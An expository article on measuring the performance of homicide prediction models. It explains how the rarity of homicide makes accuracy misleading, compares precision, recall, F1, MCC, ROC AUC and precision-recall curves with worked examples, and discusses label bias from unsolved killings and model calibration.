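# Measuring homicide prediction: rare outcomes, misleading accuracy and the choice of performance metrics

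## Homicide as a rare outcome, and how a forecast is scored

Homicide prediction is the use of statistical models to estimate who will kill, who will be killed or shot, or where a killing will happen. Researchers build these models from records that public agencies already hold, such as age and past arrests, convictions and reports of being a victim. Forecasting how offenders will behave under supervision goes back to the 1920s, but forecasts of murder are much more recent. When Philadelphia's probation department asked the University of Pennsylvania for a murder forecast in 2005, the researchers knew of no earlier example.

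Very few people kill, so a model that never predicts a killing is right more than 99 percent of the time. The choice of measure therefore strongly affects whether a model looks good. A measure of how well a model ranks people from low to high risk does not show whether its probabilities are accurate, in the sense that one in ten people given a 10 percent risk go on to kill. It also does not show whether acting on the forecasts does more good than harm.

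### What the models predict

Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009), in *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*, studied more than 60,000 people in Philadelphia who were starting probation (supervision in the community instead of prison) or parole (supervision after release). For each person they forecast whether prosecutors would file a charge of homicide or attempted homicide within two years. They chose two years as a compromise, because a longer period would make it impossible to follow more of the people, who die, go to prison or leave the city, while a shorter one would make an already rare event rarer.

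Other models forecast victims. Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, used Chicago police records to estimate who would suffer a gunshot wound, fatal or not, in the next 18 months. They left out suicides and shootings by police officers. The 18 months matched the length of a support programme for high-risk men, and that programme had used a closely related model to find participants.

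A third group of models forecasts places. Stalidis, Semertzidis and Daras (2018), in *Examining Deep Learning Architectures for Crime Classification and Prediction*, divide a city into grid cells and classify each as a hotspot or not for a given type of crime in a coming time window. They worked on crime in general, but applying their set-up to homicide shows how much the researcher's choices determine how rare the outcome is. A map 8 km square with 500-metre cells has 256 cells, which makes 93,440 cell-days in a year. If the city has 50 killings that year, at most 50 cell-days, or 0.05 percent, contain one. With weekly windows there are 13,312 cell-weeks, and the same 50 killings fall in up to 0.4 percent of them.

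### How rare homicide is

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of cases in a population in which the outcome occurs. Official statistics give a starting point for homicide. *Crime in England and Wales* (Office for National Statistics, 2026) reports that police recorded 499 homicides in the year to March 2026, or 8.1 per million people, the lowest rate since current recording practices began in the year to March 2003. For the United States, the *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (Federal Bureau of Investigation, 2026) puts the 2025 murder rate at 4.1 per 100,000, level with 1955 and 1956 as the lowest since the FBI's estimates began in 1936. Preliminary US counts for the first half of 2026 were 23 percent lower than in the same months of 2025.

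The homicide rate is about 0.8 per 100,000 people in England and Wales and 4.1 in the United States. The ratio of five to one is approximate, because the American figure covers murder and nonnegligent manslaughter, while the figure for England and Wales covers murder, manslaughter and infanticide. Counts also vary by source within one country. For the year to March 2025, the police-recorded series has 539 homicides, while the Homicide Index, a more detailed register that takes account of court decisions, has 522 victims, according to ONS. These are rates of victims, not killers, and the two can differ because some homicides have several suspects, as did 78 of the 524 deaths that police first recorded as homicides that year.

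Selecting people by a demographic trait does little to raise the base rate. Even in the first year of life, the year of age with the highest risk in England and Wales, the rate of homicide victimization is only 31.6 per million. The base rate rises much more when people are selected by their contact with the justice system. In Chicago, 0.2 percent of all residents suffered a gunshot wound within 18 months, compared with 0.9 percent of those with recent police contact. In Philadelphia, prosecutors charged 1.1 percent of people on probation or parole with homicide or attempted homicide within two years.

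Those three figures describe different events over different periods, so they are not directly comparable. Philadelphia in 2006 offers a cleaner comparison. The probation department had 52,000 clients that year, and they made up 16 percent of the city's 406 murder victims. That is about 65 people, or 125 per 100,000 clients, compared with a national murder rate of 5.7 per 100,000.

Narrowing the population, though, leaves out many people who are arrested for murder or who are shot, and a model cannot flag someone who is missing from its data. Just over 22 percent of the people whom Philadelphia police arrested for murder in 2006 were clients of the department. In Chicago, a third of the people shot had too little police contact to receive a score.

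### What the records contain

No database records who has killed, so the Philadelphia data use charges, a choice Berk and colleagues defend. Convictions come months or years after a killing, and prosecutors often have to drop cases because witnesses fail to appear, sometimes after threats. Berk and colleagues also argue that Pennsylvania's death penalty encouraged prosecutors to demand strong evidence before charging anyone, which made a charge a fair sign of guilt.

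The larger error is in the other direction, because fewer than half of Philadelphia's murders appeared to lead to an arrest. When police never identify a killer, that person stays in the data as someone who did not kill, which is a false negative in the record itself. This is separate from a model's failure to flag someone, and modelling cannot correct it.

The gap varies by country and by when a researcher extracts the data. According to ONS, as of 5 December 2025 police in England and Wales had charged no suspect in 26 percent of the homicides recorded in the year to March 2025. For the previous year, the share was 23 percent at the same stage and fell to 17 percent after another year of investigation. ONS also counts as suspects people who police believe were responsible but who have died, including by suicide. A data set made only of charges would count a man who kills his family and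 then himself as someone who did not kill. Some people who are charged may also be innocent. Of the suspects indicted for homicide over three years whose court outcome is known, courts convicted 81 percent of homicide and acquitted 14 percent.

Heller and colleagues consider these problems serious enough to abandon predicting offenders. Between 2010 and about 2015, Chicago police made an arrest in less than half of the city's killings and less than a tenth of its nonfatal shootings. If police are more likely to investigate or arrest some groups than others, a model trained on arrests reproduces that difference as if it were a difference in behaviour. Because nobody observes the true offenders, nobody can measure how far off the forecasts are. Victims are much easier to count, because most people with a gunshot wound seek medical care and Illinois law requires healthcare providers to report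 firearm injuries to the police.

Berk and colleagues treat attempted and completed homicide as the same behaviour because whether the victim dies has little to do with the person who fired. Most killings in Philadelphia involve handguns, and a victim's survival depends on where the bullet lands, how fast the paramedics arrive and how good the hospital is. Combining the two also makes the outcome more common, since most people who are shot survive. Many studies use such stand-ins for homicide, and there is a reasonable argument for some of them.

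The argument is weaker where people kill by other means. Of the 522 homicide victims in England and Wales in the year to March 2025, only 32 were shot, while 205 were killed with a knife or other sharp instrument. Knife crime would be a poor substitute for homicide because police recorded 48,774 knife offences in the year to March 2026, mostly assaults and robberies, and only 0.4 percent were homicides. A model trained on knife crime would mainly predict assault and robbery. Partners or former partners killed 40 percent of the adult female homicide victims, and there is little reason to expect a substitute based on street violence to identify those killers. "Serious violence" is broader still, and its definition can change, as it did during work on a model for West Midlands Police. A reported result for "homicide prediction" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these events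 the researchers counted.

### Scores, thresholds and the two-by-two table

Most models of this kind give each person a score, and a higher score means a higher estimated risk. The score may be a probability or only a number that ranks people. To turn scores into decisions, someone sets a threshold and flags everyone above it. Lowering the threshold flags more people, so the same model can produce very different results depending on the threshold chosen.

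When the follow-up period ends, each person falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the model flagged them and whether they killed. Suppose 100 people in a population of 100,000 will kill, a base rate of 0.1 percent. This rate is about 24 times the annual American murder rate and about a tenth of the rate of charges among Philadelphia's probationers. Suppose also that a model, at some threshold, flags 80 of the 100 killers and 5 percent of everyone else.

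| | Kills | Does not kill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 (hits) | 4,995 (false alarms) | 5,075 |
| Not flagged | 20 (misses) | 94,905 (correctly left alone) | 94,925 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

People who have the outcome are called positives, and the rest are called negatives. Class imbalance is a large difference in size between the two groups, here 100 positives and 99,900 negatives. A false alarm is also called a false positive, and a miss is also called a false negative.

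Four measures come straight from the table:

- **Accuracy** is the share of all people whom the model classifies correctly. Here it is (80 + 94,905) / 100,000, or 95.0 percent.
- **Precision**, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who do kill: 80 / 5,075, or 1.6 percent.
- **Recall**, or sensitivity, is the share of killers whom the model flags: 80 / 100, or 80 percent.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of non-killers whom the model flags: 4,995 / 99,900, or 5 percent. One minus this rate is specificity.

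Precision and recall have the same numerator, the 80 hits, but precision divides it by the row total, everyone the model flags, and recall divides it by the column total, everyone who kills. The two are easy to confuse, and the mistake is serious when the outcome is rare. In the example, it is true that "the model catches 80 percent of killers", but the similar claim that "80 percent of the people it flags are killers" is wrong by a factor of about 50. For every killer the model flags, it also flags about 62 people who will not kill.

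### Why the useful model has the lower accuracy

A rule that flags nobody is wrong about the 100 killers and right about the other 99,900 people, so its accuracy is 99.9 percent. Its recall is zero, and its precision is undefined because it flags no one. Its accuracy is still almost five percentage points higher than the model's, even though the model finds 80 of the 100 killers by flagging about 5 percent of the population.

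The reason is visible if one writes accuracy in terms of the other measures:

accuracy = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false positive rate)

With a base rate of 0.001, recall has a weight of one thousandth in accuracy, so raising it from zero to 80 percent adds only 0.08 percentage points. The false positive rate has a weight of 0.999, so flagging 5 percent of the non-killers lowers accuracy by almost 5 points. Heller and colleagues left accuracy out of their evaluation because correctly classified non-victims would have made up nearly all of it.

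Flagging nobody produces one error for each killer. A model removes one of those errors with every hit and adds one with every false alarm, so it makes fewer errors than flagging nobody only if its hits outnumber its false alarms. That requires a precision above 50 percent. With 80 hits, the model in the example would need fewer than 80 false alarms among the 99,900 people who do not kill, a false positive rate below 0.08 percent instead of 5 percent.

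Even a far better model would fail this test. If a model flagged 1,000 people, including all 100 killers, one in ten of those flagged would go on to kill, a hundred times the average risk. But its 900 false alarms would leave it with an accuracy of 99.1 percent, still below that of the rule that flags nobody.

The same arithmetic applies during training. If an algorithm is set to make as few errors as possible, and all errors count the same, it does best by flagging a person only when their probability of killing is above one half. Hardly anyone in a general population, or even among people on probation, has a risk that high. A classification tree, for example, splits the training cases into smaller and smaller groups by characteristics such as age and past convictions, then labels each group with its most common outcome. A group in which 10 percent kill is therefore labeled "no homicide",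 just like a group in which nobody does.

Berk and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard method that estimates a probability for each person, to 30,000 of their cases, 322 of which had ended in a charge. The model classified two people as future killers, one of them correctly. Its overall error was about 1 percent, the same as predicting that nobody would be charged. The researchers rejected that blanket prediction because all its errors would be misses, the kind the probation department most wanted to avoid. Accuracy doesn't reflect that preference, because it counts a missed killing and an unnecessary flag equally.

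### How unsolved killings change the figures

These calculations assume that the columns of the table are correct. They are wrong when the outcome is whether someone was charged, and the errors affect some measures more than others. Suppose prosecutors charge only 50 of the 100 killers, chosen by chance, and no innocent people. On average, 40 of the 80 flagged killers and 10 of the 20 missed ones will have a charge. Recall on the recorded data is still 80 percent (40 out of 50). Precision falls to 40 out of 5,075, or 0.8 percent, half its true value, because the other 40 flagged killers now count as false alarms. The accuracy of flagging nobody rises to 99.95 percent.

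It is optimistic to assume that chance determines which killers are charged. Police may find it easier to identify a killer who already has a long record, and a long record also tends to raise the model's score. If the model had flagged 45 of the 50 charged killers, recall on the recorded data would be 90 percent, while its true recall would still be 80 percent. A study that tests its forecasts only against charges cannot show whether its recall is inflated in this way.

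## What precision, recall and the curves show when the outcome is rare

### Precision and the base rate

Even if the records are correct and every killer in the population of 100,000 is known, the model still has a recall of 80 percent and a precision of 1.6 percent. The base rate and the false positive rate explain the whole gap between the two figures.

Write π for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. Killers whom the model flags make up a share π × r of the population. Non-killers whom it flags make up a share (1 − π) × f. Dividing the first share by the sum of the two gives precision:

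precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

In the example this is 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.04995), or 1.6 percent. The same relation is easier to use in odds, the number of killers for each non-killer:

odds after a flag = π / (1 − π) × r / f

Before anyone is flagged, the odds that a person will kill are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by recall divided by the false positive rate, which is 0.80 / 0.05, or 16. The odds become 16 to 999, or about 1 to 62. The flag gives a lot of information about a person, but the starting odds are so low that a flagged person is still very unlikely to kill.

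The formula also gives the false positive rate needed for a chosen precision. For a precision of 50 percent, the odds after a flag must be 1 to 1, so r / f must be 999. With recall at 80 percent, the false positive rate can then be no higher than 0.08 percent, the same limit as for beating the rule that flags nobody. Even a precision of 10 percent requires a false positive rate no higher than about 0.7 percent.

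Psychologists described the problem of predicting rare outcomes in the 1950s, when they were using test scores to diagnose patients. In *Detection of Suicidal Patients* (1954), Rosen described how the rarity of suicide limits its prediction and pointed out that the same limits apply to any infrequent event. Meehl and Rosen generalized the argument in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955). They called a test efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, a later paper in *Psychological Science*, they also noticed that their colleagues tended to confuse the probability of a sign given a diagnosis (recall) with the probability of the diagnosis given the sign (precision). Because their standard of efficiency counts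 correct decisions, it has the same weakness as accuracy.

### Several scores for the same model

Researchers who distrust accuracy often report a single number that combines two or more of the basic measures. Three are common.

- **Balanced accuracy** is the average of recall and specificity: (80 + 95) / 2, or 87.5 percent.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which equals 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses). Here it is 160 / 5,175, or 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1.
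- **The Matthews correlation coefficient**, or MCC, is the ordinary correlation between two columns of zeros and ones, one for whether the model flagged each person and one for whether they killed. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. Here it is 0.11.

A reader who saw only the balanced accuracy would think the model excellent, and one who saw only the F1 would think it nearly useless. Li (2024), in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*, rewrites a long list of such measures in terms of the base rate, recall and specificity, which makes the source of the disagreement visible. In the notation used here, the formula for MCC becomes

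MCC = (r − f) / √[(rπ/(1 − π) + f) × ((1 − f)(1 − π)/π + 1 − r)]

The base rate appears in this formula and in the one for F1, but not in the one for balanced accuracy. In the table, recall stays at 80 percent and the false positive rate at 5 percent, and only the base rate changes.

| Base rate | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Precision | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0041% (US murder rate, one year) | 95.0% | 87.5% | 0.07% | 0.001 | 0.02 |
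| 0.1% (the example) | 95.0% | 87.5% | 1.6% | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 1.1% (charges among Philadelphia's probationers and parolees) | 94.8% | 87.5% | 15.1% | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 50% (equal numbers) | 87.5% | 87.5% | 94.1% | 0.86 | 0.76 |

In practice, recall and the false positive rate would also vary between populations because the people differ. But the table shows how much of a score can come from the population alone.

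Balanced accuracy is the accuracy the model would have if half the population were killers. One percentage point of recall counts as much as one percentage point of the false positive rate. In the example, a point of recall is one killer and a point of the false positive rate is 999 people who will not kill, so a change that caught one more killer by flagging 900 more non-killers would raise balanced accuracy. Some people may think that exchange fair, but a researcher who reports balanced accuracy accepts it without discussion. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) note in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that maximising the Youden index implies that the right threshold is the base rate. The Youden index is recall plus specificity minus one, so it always picks the same threshold as balanced accuracy. For homicide, using the base rate as the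 threshold would mean flagging everyone whose risk is above average.

F1 leaves out the 94,905 people whom the model correctly did not flag, so adding a million more of them would not change it. Its denominator counts a false alarm the same as a miss, which is the fault that made accuracy unsuitable. Variants of F1 change these weights. F2, which treats recall as twice as important as precision, is 0.07 here. Flagging 5,075 people at random would give an F1 of 0.002, so the model's 0.03, though low, is about 16 times what chance would produce.

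MCC uses all four cells of the table, but when the outcome is rare it behaves much like F1. Nearly everyone the model does not flag is a non-killer, so MCC is close to the square root of precision times recall. In the example, this approximation gives 0.112, and the exact value is 0.108. MCC therefore falls when precision falls. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes that MCC has a reputation for handling imbalance well, but that its dependence on a threshold can make it unstable when imbalance is extreme.

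Van Calster and colleagues have a more basic objection to accuracy, F1 and the other measures computed from the two-by-two table. They call a measure proper if, on average, no model can score better on it than one that uses the true probabilities. Measures computed from the table are proper only when the threshold is 0.5 or the base rate. At any other threshold, a researcher who tunes a model to one of them can prefer a model with wrong probabilities to one with right ones. Of the 32 measures Van Calster and colleagues reviewed, only F1 was neither proper nor clearly focused on either statistical performance or the consequences of decisions.

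### Building the two curves

All the scores above depend on one threshold, whereas a curve shows the model's performance at every threshold. Suppose a model ranks 12 people by risk, and the two who will kill come second and fifth. The curve starts at a threshold so high that the model flags nobody, and each step lowers the threshold just enough to flag one more person.

| People flagged | Person just added | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
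|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | does not kill | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | kills | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 3 | does not kill | 50% | 20% | 33% |
| 4 | does not kill | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| 5 | kills | 100% | 30% | 40% |
| 12 | everyone else | 100% | 100% | 17% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate. As the threshold falls, the curve goes from the bottom left to the top right, moving up with each killer flagged and right with each non-killer flagged. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall for the same rows. It usually starts high and falls as the threshold comes down, though not smoothly, as the rise in precision from 25 to 40 percent shows.

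The area under the ROC curve, or ROC AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen killer scores above a randomly chosen non-killer. The killer in second place outranks nine of the ten non-killers and the one in fifth place outranks seven, so the model orders 16 of the 20 possible pairs correctly and its ROC AUC is 0.80. A random ranking averages 0.5. Average precision, the usual summary of the precision-recall curve, is the mean of the precision values at each killer's place in the ranking. Here it is the mean of 50 and 40 percent, or 0.45.

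Average precision is one way to estimate the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC. Another is to join the points and measure the area beneath them. Joining points with straight lines is correct on an ROC plot but not on a precision-recall plot, because precision does not change in a straight line between points. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, give an example with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, a base rate of 0.8 percent. The model has one known point, with perfect precision at 2 percent recall. Joining that point to the ends of the curve with straight lines gives an area of 0.50, while the correct interpolation gives 0.031. With outcomes as rare as homicide, two analysts could report very different areas for the same model because they joined the points differently.

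### How the base rate moves the curves

Recall depends only on the killers and the false positive rate only on the non-killers. If a data set contains ten times as many non-killers with the same distribution of scores, ten times as many score above any threshold, so the false positive rate and the ROC curve do not change. In the small example, replacing each non-killer with ten identical ones lowers the base rate from 17 to 2 percent and leaves the ROC AUC at 0.80. Average precision drops from 0.45 to 0.08, because 10 non-killers now rank above the first killer and 30 above the second.

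Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment on a larger scale in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. They simulated three models of different quality on data sets of 10,000 cases, with one positive for every 1, 9 or 99 negatives, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. Each model's typical ROC AUC stayed the same at all three ratios, while its AUPRC changed drastically.

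The chance level also depends on the base rate. If someone flags people at random, the share of killers among those flagged is, on average, the base rate, however many people they flag. The baseline of a precision-recall plot is therefore a flat line at the base rate, and a random ranking has an AUPRC of about 0.001 in the example of 100,000 people. An AUPRC of 0.05 would be about 50 times the chance level there, but far below it in a sample where half the people had killed.

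In fact an AUPRC of 0.05 would be impossible in such a sample. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, proved that even the worst possible ranking, with every negative ahead of every positive, has an AUPRC of

1 + (1 − π) ln(1 − π) / π

The minimum AUPRC is about 0.0005 at a base rate of 0.1 percent, 0.005 at 1 percent and 0.31 at 50 percent. A researcher who discards negatives until half the sample is positive therefore raises the minimum by about 0.3 without improving the model.

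Several researchers have tried to correct for this. Boyd and colleagues subtract the minimum and rescale the rest so that every data set has a range from 0 to 1. Richardson and colleagues tested simpler corrections, such as subtracting the base rate or dividing by it, and none of them removed the dependence, because the effect of the base rate also varies with the shape of each model's curve. Another proposal replaces precision with precision gain, and *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for analysing model performance, includes it:

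precision gain = (precision − π) / ((1 − π) × precision)

Substituting the formula for precision reduces precision gain to 1 − f / r, so the base rate cancels. The example model has a precision gain of 1 − 0.05 / 0.80, or 0.94. This value can be compared between populations, but it doesn't show that 62 of every 63 people the model flags will not kill.

ROC AUC also depends on the population. The proof that it stays constant as non-killers are added assumes that the new ones are as hard to tell from killers as the existing ones. Suppose we add 90 non-killers to the original 12 people, and all 90 score below both killers. The base rate is again 2 percent, but ROC AUC rises from 0.80 to 0.98, while average precision stays at 0.45. Richardson and colleagues found the same pattern when they added low-scoring negatives to real data on antibodies. If a model of who will kill covers a whole city,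 its data include small children, whom any sensible model ranks at the bottom. Including them raises the ROC AUC, although the people at the top of the list are the same.

### Thresholds that nobody would use

ROC AUC averages performance over all thresholds, most of which are irrelevant when the outcome is rare. In the example of 100,000 people, every threshold with a false positive rate above 5 percent flags at least 4,995 people who will not kill. Those thresholds cover 95 percent of the width of the ROC plot. If an agency could work with only 500 people, the thresholds it could use would cover the leftmost half of one percent of that width.

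Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated two models with the same ROC AUC, 0.80. In the first, here called the early model, the negatives cluster at low scores and the positives are spread evenly over the scale, so the highest scores belong mostly to positives. In the second, the late model, the positives cluster at high scores and the negatives are spread evenly, so many negatives also score very high. The table applies these score distributions to the population with 100 killers among 100,000 people.

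| | Early model | Late model |
|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AUPRC | 0.12 | 0.003 |
| Killers among the 100 highest scores (expected) | 17 | fewer than 1 |
| Killers among the 1,000 highest scores (expected) | 31 | 4 |
| False alarms needed to flag 95 of the 100 killers | 81,400 | 52,700 |

For a support programme with 1,000 places, the early model is about eight times as good. The late model does better only when the threshold is low enough to flag more than a quarter of the population, which no agency is likely to do. ROC AUC counts the late model's performance at those thresholds in full, so the two models tie.

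The rows for the 100 and 1,000 highest scores show top-k metrics, where k is the number of people flagged. Precision at k is the share of those k people who have the outcome, and recall at k is the share of all positives who are among them. For the early model, precision at 1,000 is 3.1 percent and recall at 1,000 is 31 percent. Dividing precision at k by the base rate gives the lift, which is 31 here, meaning the list contains 31 times as many killers as a random list of the same length would on average.

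These metrics match the decision an agency faces when it has a fixed number of places, but k has to come from outside the model. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on detecting rare cases, sets k equal to the expected number of positives. In a data set where 0.17 percent of credit card transactions are fraudulent, it flags the top 0.17 percent. False alarms and misses are then equal in number, so precision, recall and F1 are all the same. This choice of k is convenient for comparing methods, but it isn't based on how many people an agency can help.

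The maximum value of a top-k metric depends on the base rate. With 100 killers in the population, precision at 1,000 cannot exceed 10 percent, and recall at 50 cannot exceed 50 percent. Top-k metrics are also based on few cases. If a list of 100 people contains 17 killers on average, chance alone could easily make it 10 in one period and 24 in another, so a small difference between two models at the top of the list is weak evidence that one is better.

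The partial AUC is a compromise between the full ROC curve and a single list. It measures the area only up to a chosen false positive rate. Richardson and colleagues use a limit of 10 percent, following the practice in their field, and rescale the result so that chance still gives 0.5. The partial AUC separates models that find true cases early in the ranking from those that find them late, and it stays constant when the base rate changes. For homicide the limit would have to be much lower, because 10 percent of the non-killers in the example is 9,990 people. A limit of 0.1 percent would allow about 100 false alarms. Richardson and colleagues recommend changing the limit only by factors of ten so that studies remain comparable. Van Calster and colleagues object that no principle of decision-making supports cutting the curve at a fixed false positive rate, because the tolerable rate depends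 on the base rate and on recall.

### The dispute over ROC AUC and AUPRC

For about twenty years, many researchers have held that precision-recall curves are better than ROC curves for rare outcomes, usually citing Davis and Goadrich. Davis and Goadrich compared two cancer-detection algorithms whose ROC curves both looked close to perfect, but whose precision-recall curves showed a great deal of room for improvement and that one algorithm was clearly better. They explained that when there are very many negatives, a large change in the number of false alarms barely changes the false positive rate.

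Davis and Goadrich also proved that, on a given data set, the points on a model's ROC curve and precision-recall curve correspond one to one. If one model's ROC curve is never below another's, its precision-recall curve is also never below the other model's. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) proves that the best possible ranking has the lowest false positive rate at every level of recall and therefore the highest AUPRC. That ranking orders people by true risk, or equivalently by how much more common their characteristics are among positives than among negatives.

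The two areas can therefore rank two models differently only when both models are imperfect and their curves cross. In another example from Davis and Goadrich, with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, one model has a ROC AUC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514, and the other has 0.875 and 0.038. The first model puts more than half of the positives near the top of its ranking.

Saito and Rehmsmeier found a similar conflict in real data when they compared tools that search for microRNA genes. The test set had 111 positives and 13,444 negatives, a base rate of 0.8 percent. RNAmicro had the highest ROC AUC, 0.886, but an AUPRC of 0.054, while MiRFinder had the highest AUPRC, 0.106, but a ROC AUC of only 0.772. They also took one point on the late model's ROC curve, where it finds 500 of 1,000 positives. At that point it produces 160 false alarms with 1,000 negatives and 1,600 with 10,000, so precision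 falls from about 75 to about 25 percent while the point on the ROC plot doesn't move. They concluded that ROC plots can mislead people about how reliable a model's predictions will be.

Richardson and colleagues accept this arithmetic but disagree with the conclusion. Anyone who knows the base rate can calculate precision from a point on the ROC curve, so the curve doesn't conceal it. They see the curve as a description of the model itself, and precision as a description of how the model performs in one particular population. They also point out that ROC AUC can fail to separate models when the classes are balanced. Saito and Rehmsmeier's early and late models have the same ROC AUC, 0.80, even with equal numbers of positives and negatives, so rarity cannot be the reason the scores match.

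Li's evidence for ROC AUC comes from the records of 6,214 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, 45 percent of whom reoffended. Li made 156 versions of the data with reoffending rates from about 8 to 83 percent, trained five kinds of model on each version and ranked them by each metric. ROC AUC stayed nearly constant across the versions and gave the most stable rankings. The variance of gradient boosting's rank, for example, was 0.27 under ROC AUC, 0.59 under MCC and 1.26 under F1.

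Li's results support using ROC AUC to evaluate homicide models less strongly than they appear to. Li compared it with metrics calculated at a fixed threshold of 0.5 and did not include AUPRC. The lowest base rate was 8 percent, 80 times that of the example, and ROC AUC already fluctuated somewhat at the low end. Stability also does not necessarily make a metric useful. ROC AUC is stable because it leaves out the base rate, which an agency needs to judge how many people it would flag wrongly.

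The most detailed criticism of AUPRC is *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which proves that AUPRC and ROC AUC weight false alarms differently. Both measures start from the false positive rates found by setting the threshold at each positive's score in turn. ROC AUC is one minus the average of those rates. AUPRC first divides each rate by the share of the whole population that the model flags at that threshold, so errors near the top of the ranking, where the model flags few people, count for much more.

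In the ranking of 12 people, moving the killer in second place up to first raises ROC AUC from 0.80 to 0.85 and average precision from 0.45 to 0.70. Moving the other killer from fifth to fourth place instead raises ROC AUC by the same amount, but average precision only to 0.50. Which correction is more valuable depends on how someone will use the list, and McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric should depend on that use, not on class imbalance.

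McDermott and colleagues also argue that AUPRC can be unfair when one group has a much lower base rate than another, because members of that group mostly have low scores and ranking them better raises AUPRC only a little. They proved that when that base rate is low enough, and the model's probabilities for that group are right, the single correction to the ranking that raises AUPRC most is within the group with the higher base rate. In simulations with base rates of 5 and 1 percent, choosing models by AUPRC improved the ranking mainly in the 5 percent group, and in one version it worsened the ranking in the other group. Choosing by ROC AUC improved the ranking in both. On four real data sets, results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates, but the bias towards the higher-rate group grew with the difference in base rates.

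If the outcome were an arrest or a charge, unequal policing could raise one group's recorded base rate, and AUPRC would then favour models that rank that group well.

McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that called AUPRC better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 gave no source and 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. The most frequent citation was Davis and Goadrich, who recommended looking at the precision-recall curve but did not say that the area under it should replace ROC AUC.

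Newer work disagrees on whether ROC AUC is misleading when the outcome is rare. Van Calster and colleagues write that "there are no grounds to call AUROC misleading", and they include it among the few measures that every medical study should report. They criticise AUPRC for mixing ranking quality with an unstated judgement about errors. A journal version of their guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Yet *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to choosing metrics, describes ROC AUC as potentially deceptive under severe imbalance, and *VAE-Inf* repeats the point, citing Saito and Rehmsmeier.

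The critics of AUPRC are right that rarity does not distort ROC AUC, but their advice is harder to apply to homicide. McDermott and colleagues recommend ROC AUC when misses are especially harmful, since a user would then set a low threshold and care about positives with low scores. A missed killing is as serious as a miss can be, but no agency can act on a threshold that flags half a city. Because programme places are limited, the threshold has to be high, and performance near the top of the ranking matters most. AUPRC gives more weight to that part of the ranking, but its weights do not depend on the number of places. Precision and recall at the actual length of the list measure performance at the top directly, and calculating them separately for each group would reveal the unfairness that McDermott and colleagues warn about. Heller and colleagues, who had a programme with limited places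 in mind, also left ROC AUC out of their evaluation.

ROC AUC remains useful for comparing models across populations with different base rates, provided that people who have the outcome are about equally hard to distinguish from those who don't in each population. An AUPRC means little without the base rate. Neither metric shows whether the predicted probabilities are right, because both depend only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change ROC AUC or AUPRC, but doctors who followed the model would then advise even women at extremely high risk against advanced surgery.

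## Calibration, the price of errors and the choice of threshold

A support programme with 1,000 places can offer them to the 1,000 people with the highest scores without knowing anyone's actual risk. But a judge deciding about one defendant, or a city deciding how many places to pay for, needs to know whether a high score means a risk of 1 percent or 20 percent.

### Checking the probabilities

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 2 percent of the people given a 2 percent risk go on to kill. The least strict check, calibration in the large, compares the average prediction with the base rate. The sum of everyone's probabilities is the expected number of killers. If that sum is 500 in the population of 100,000 and 100 people kill, the ratio of observed to expected killers is 0.2, when it should be 1. Some researchers instead report the difference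 between the average prediction and the base rate. Here that is 0.4 percentage points, which looks negligible even though the model has overstated the risk fivefold, so the ratio is the better measure for a rare outcome.

The calibration slope shows whether the predictions have the right spread. To find it, researchers fit a second logistic regression, in which the only predictor is the model's own forecast in log odds:

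log odds of killing = a + b × log odds predicted by the model

The slope, b, is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means that the model's predictions are too extreme, overestimating the highest risks and underestimating the lowest. Suppose the slope is 0.5 and the model is right about people whose predicted risk equals the base rate of 0.1 percent. If it predicts that someone has 100 times their odds, a risk of 9.1 percent, that person's true odds are only 10 times theirs, a risk of 1 percent. Slopes below 1 are typical of models that have fitted chance patterns in their training data, and rarity can make the problem worse. In simulations reported in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025), predicted probabilities became more inflated as the rarer class shrank.

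A calibration plot compares predicted probabilities with observed outcomes across the whole range of risk. Researchers sort people by predicted probability, divide them into groups, often ten of equal size, and plot the share of each group that had the outcome against the group's average prediction. If the probabilities are right, the points lie on the diagonal.

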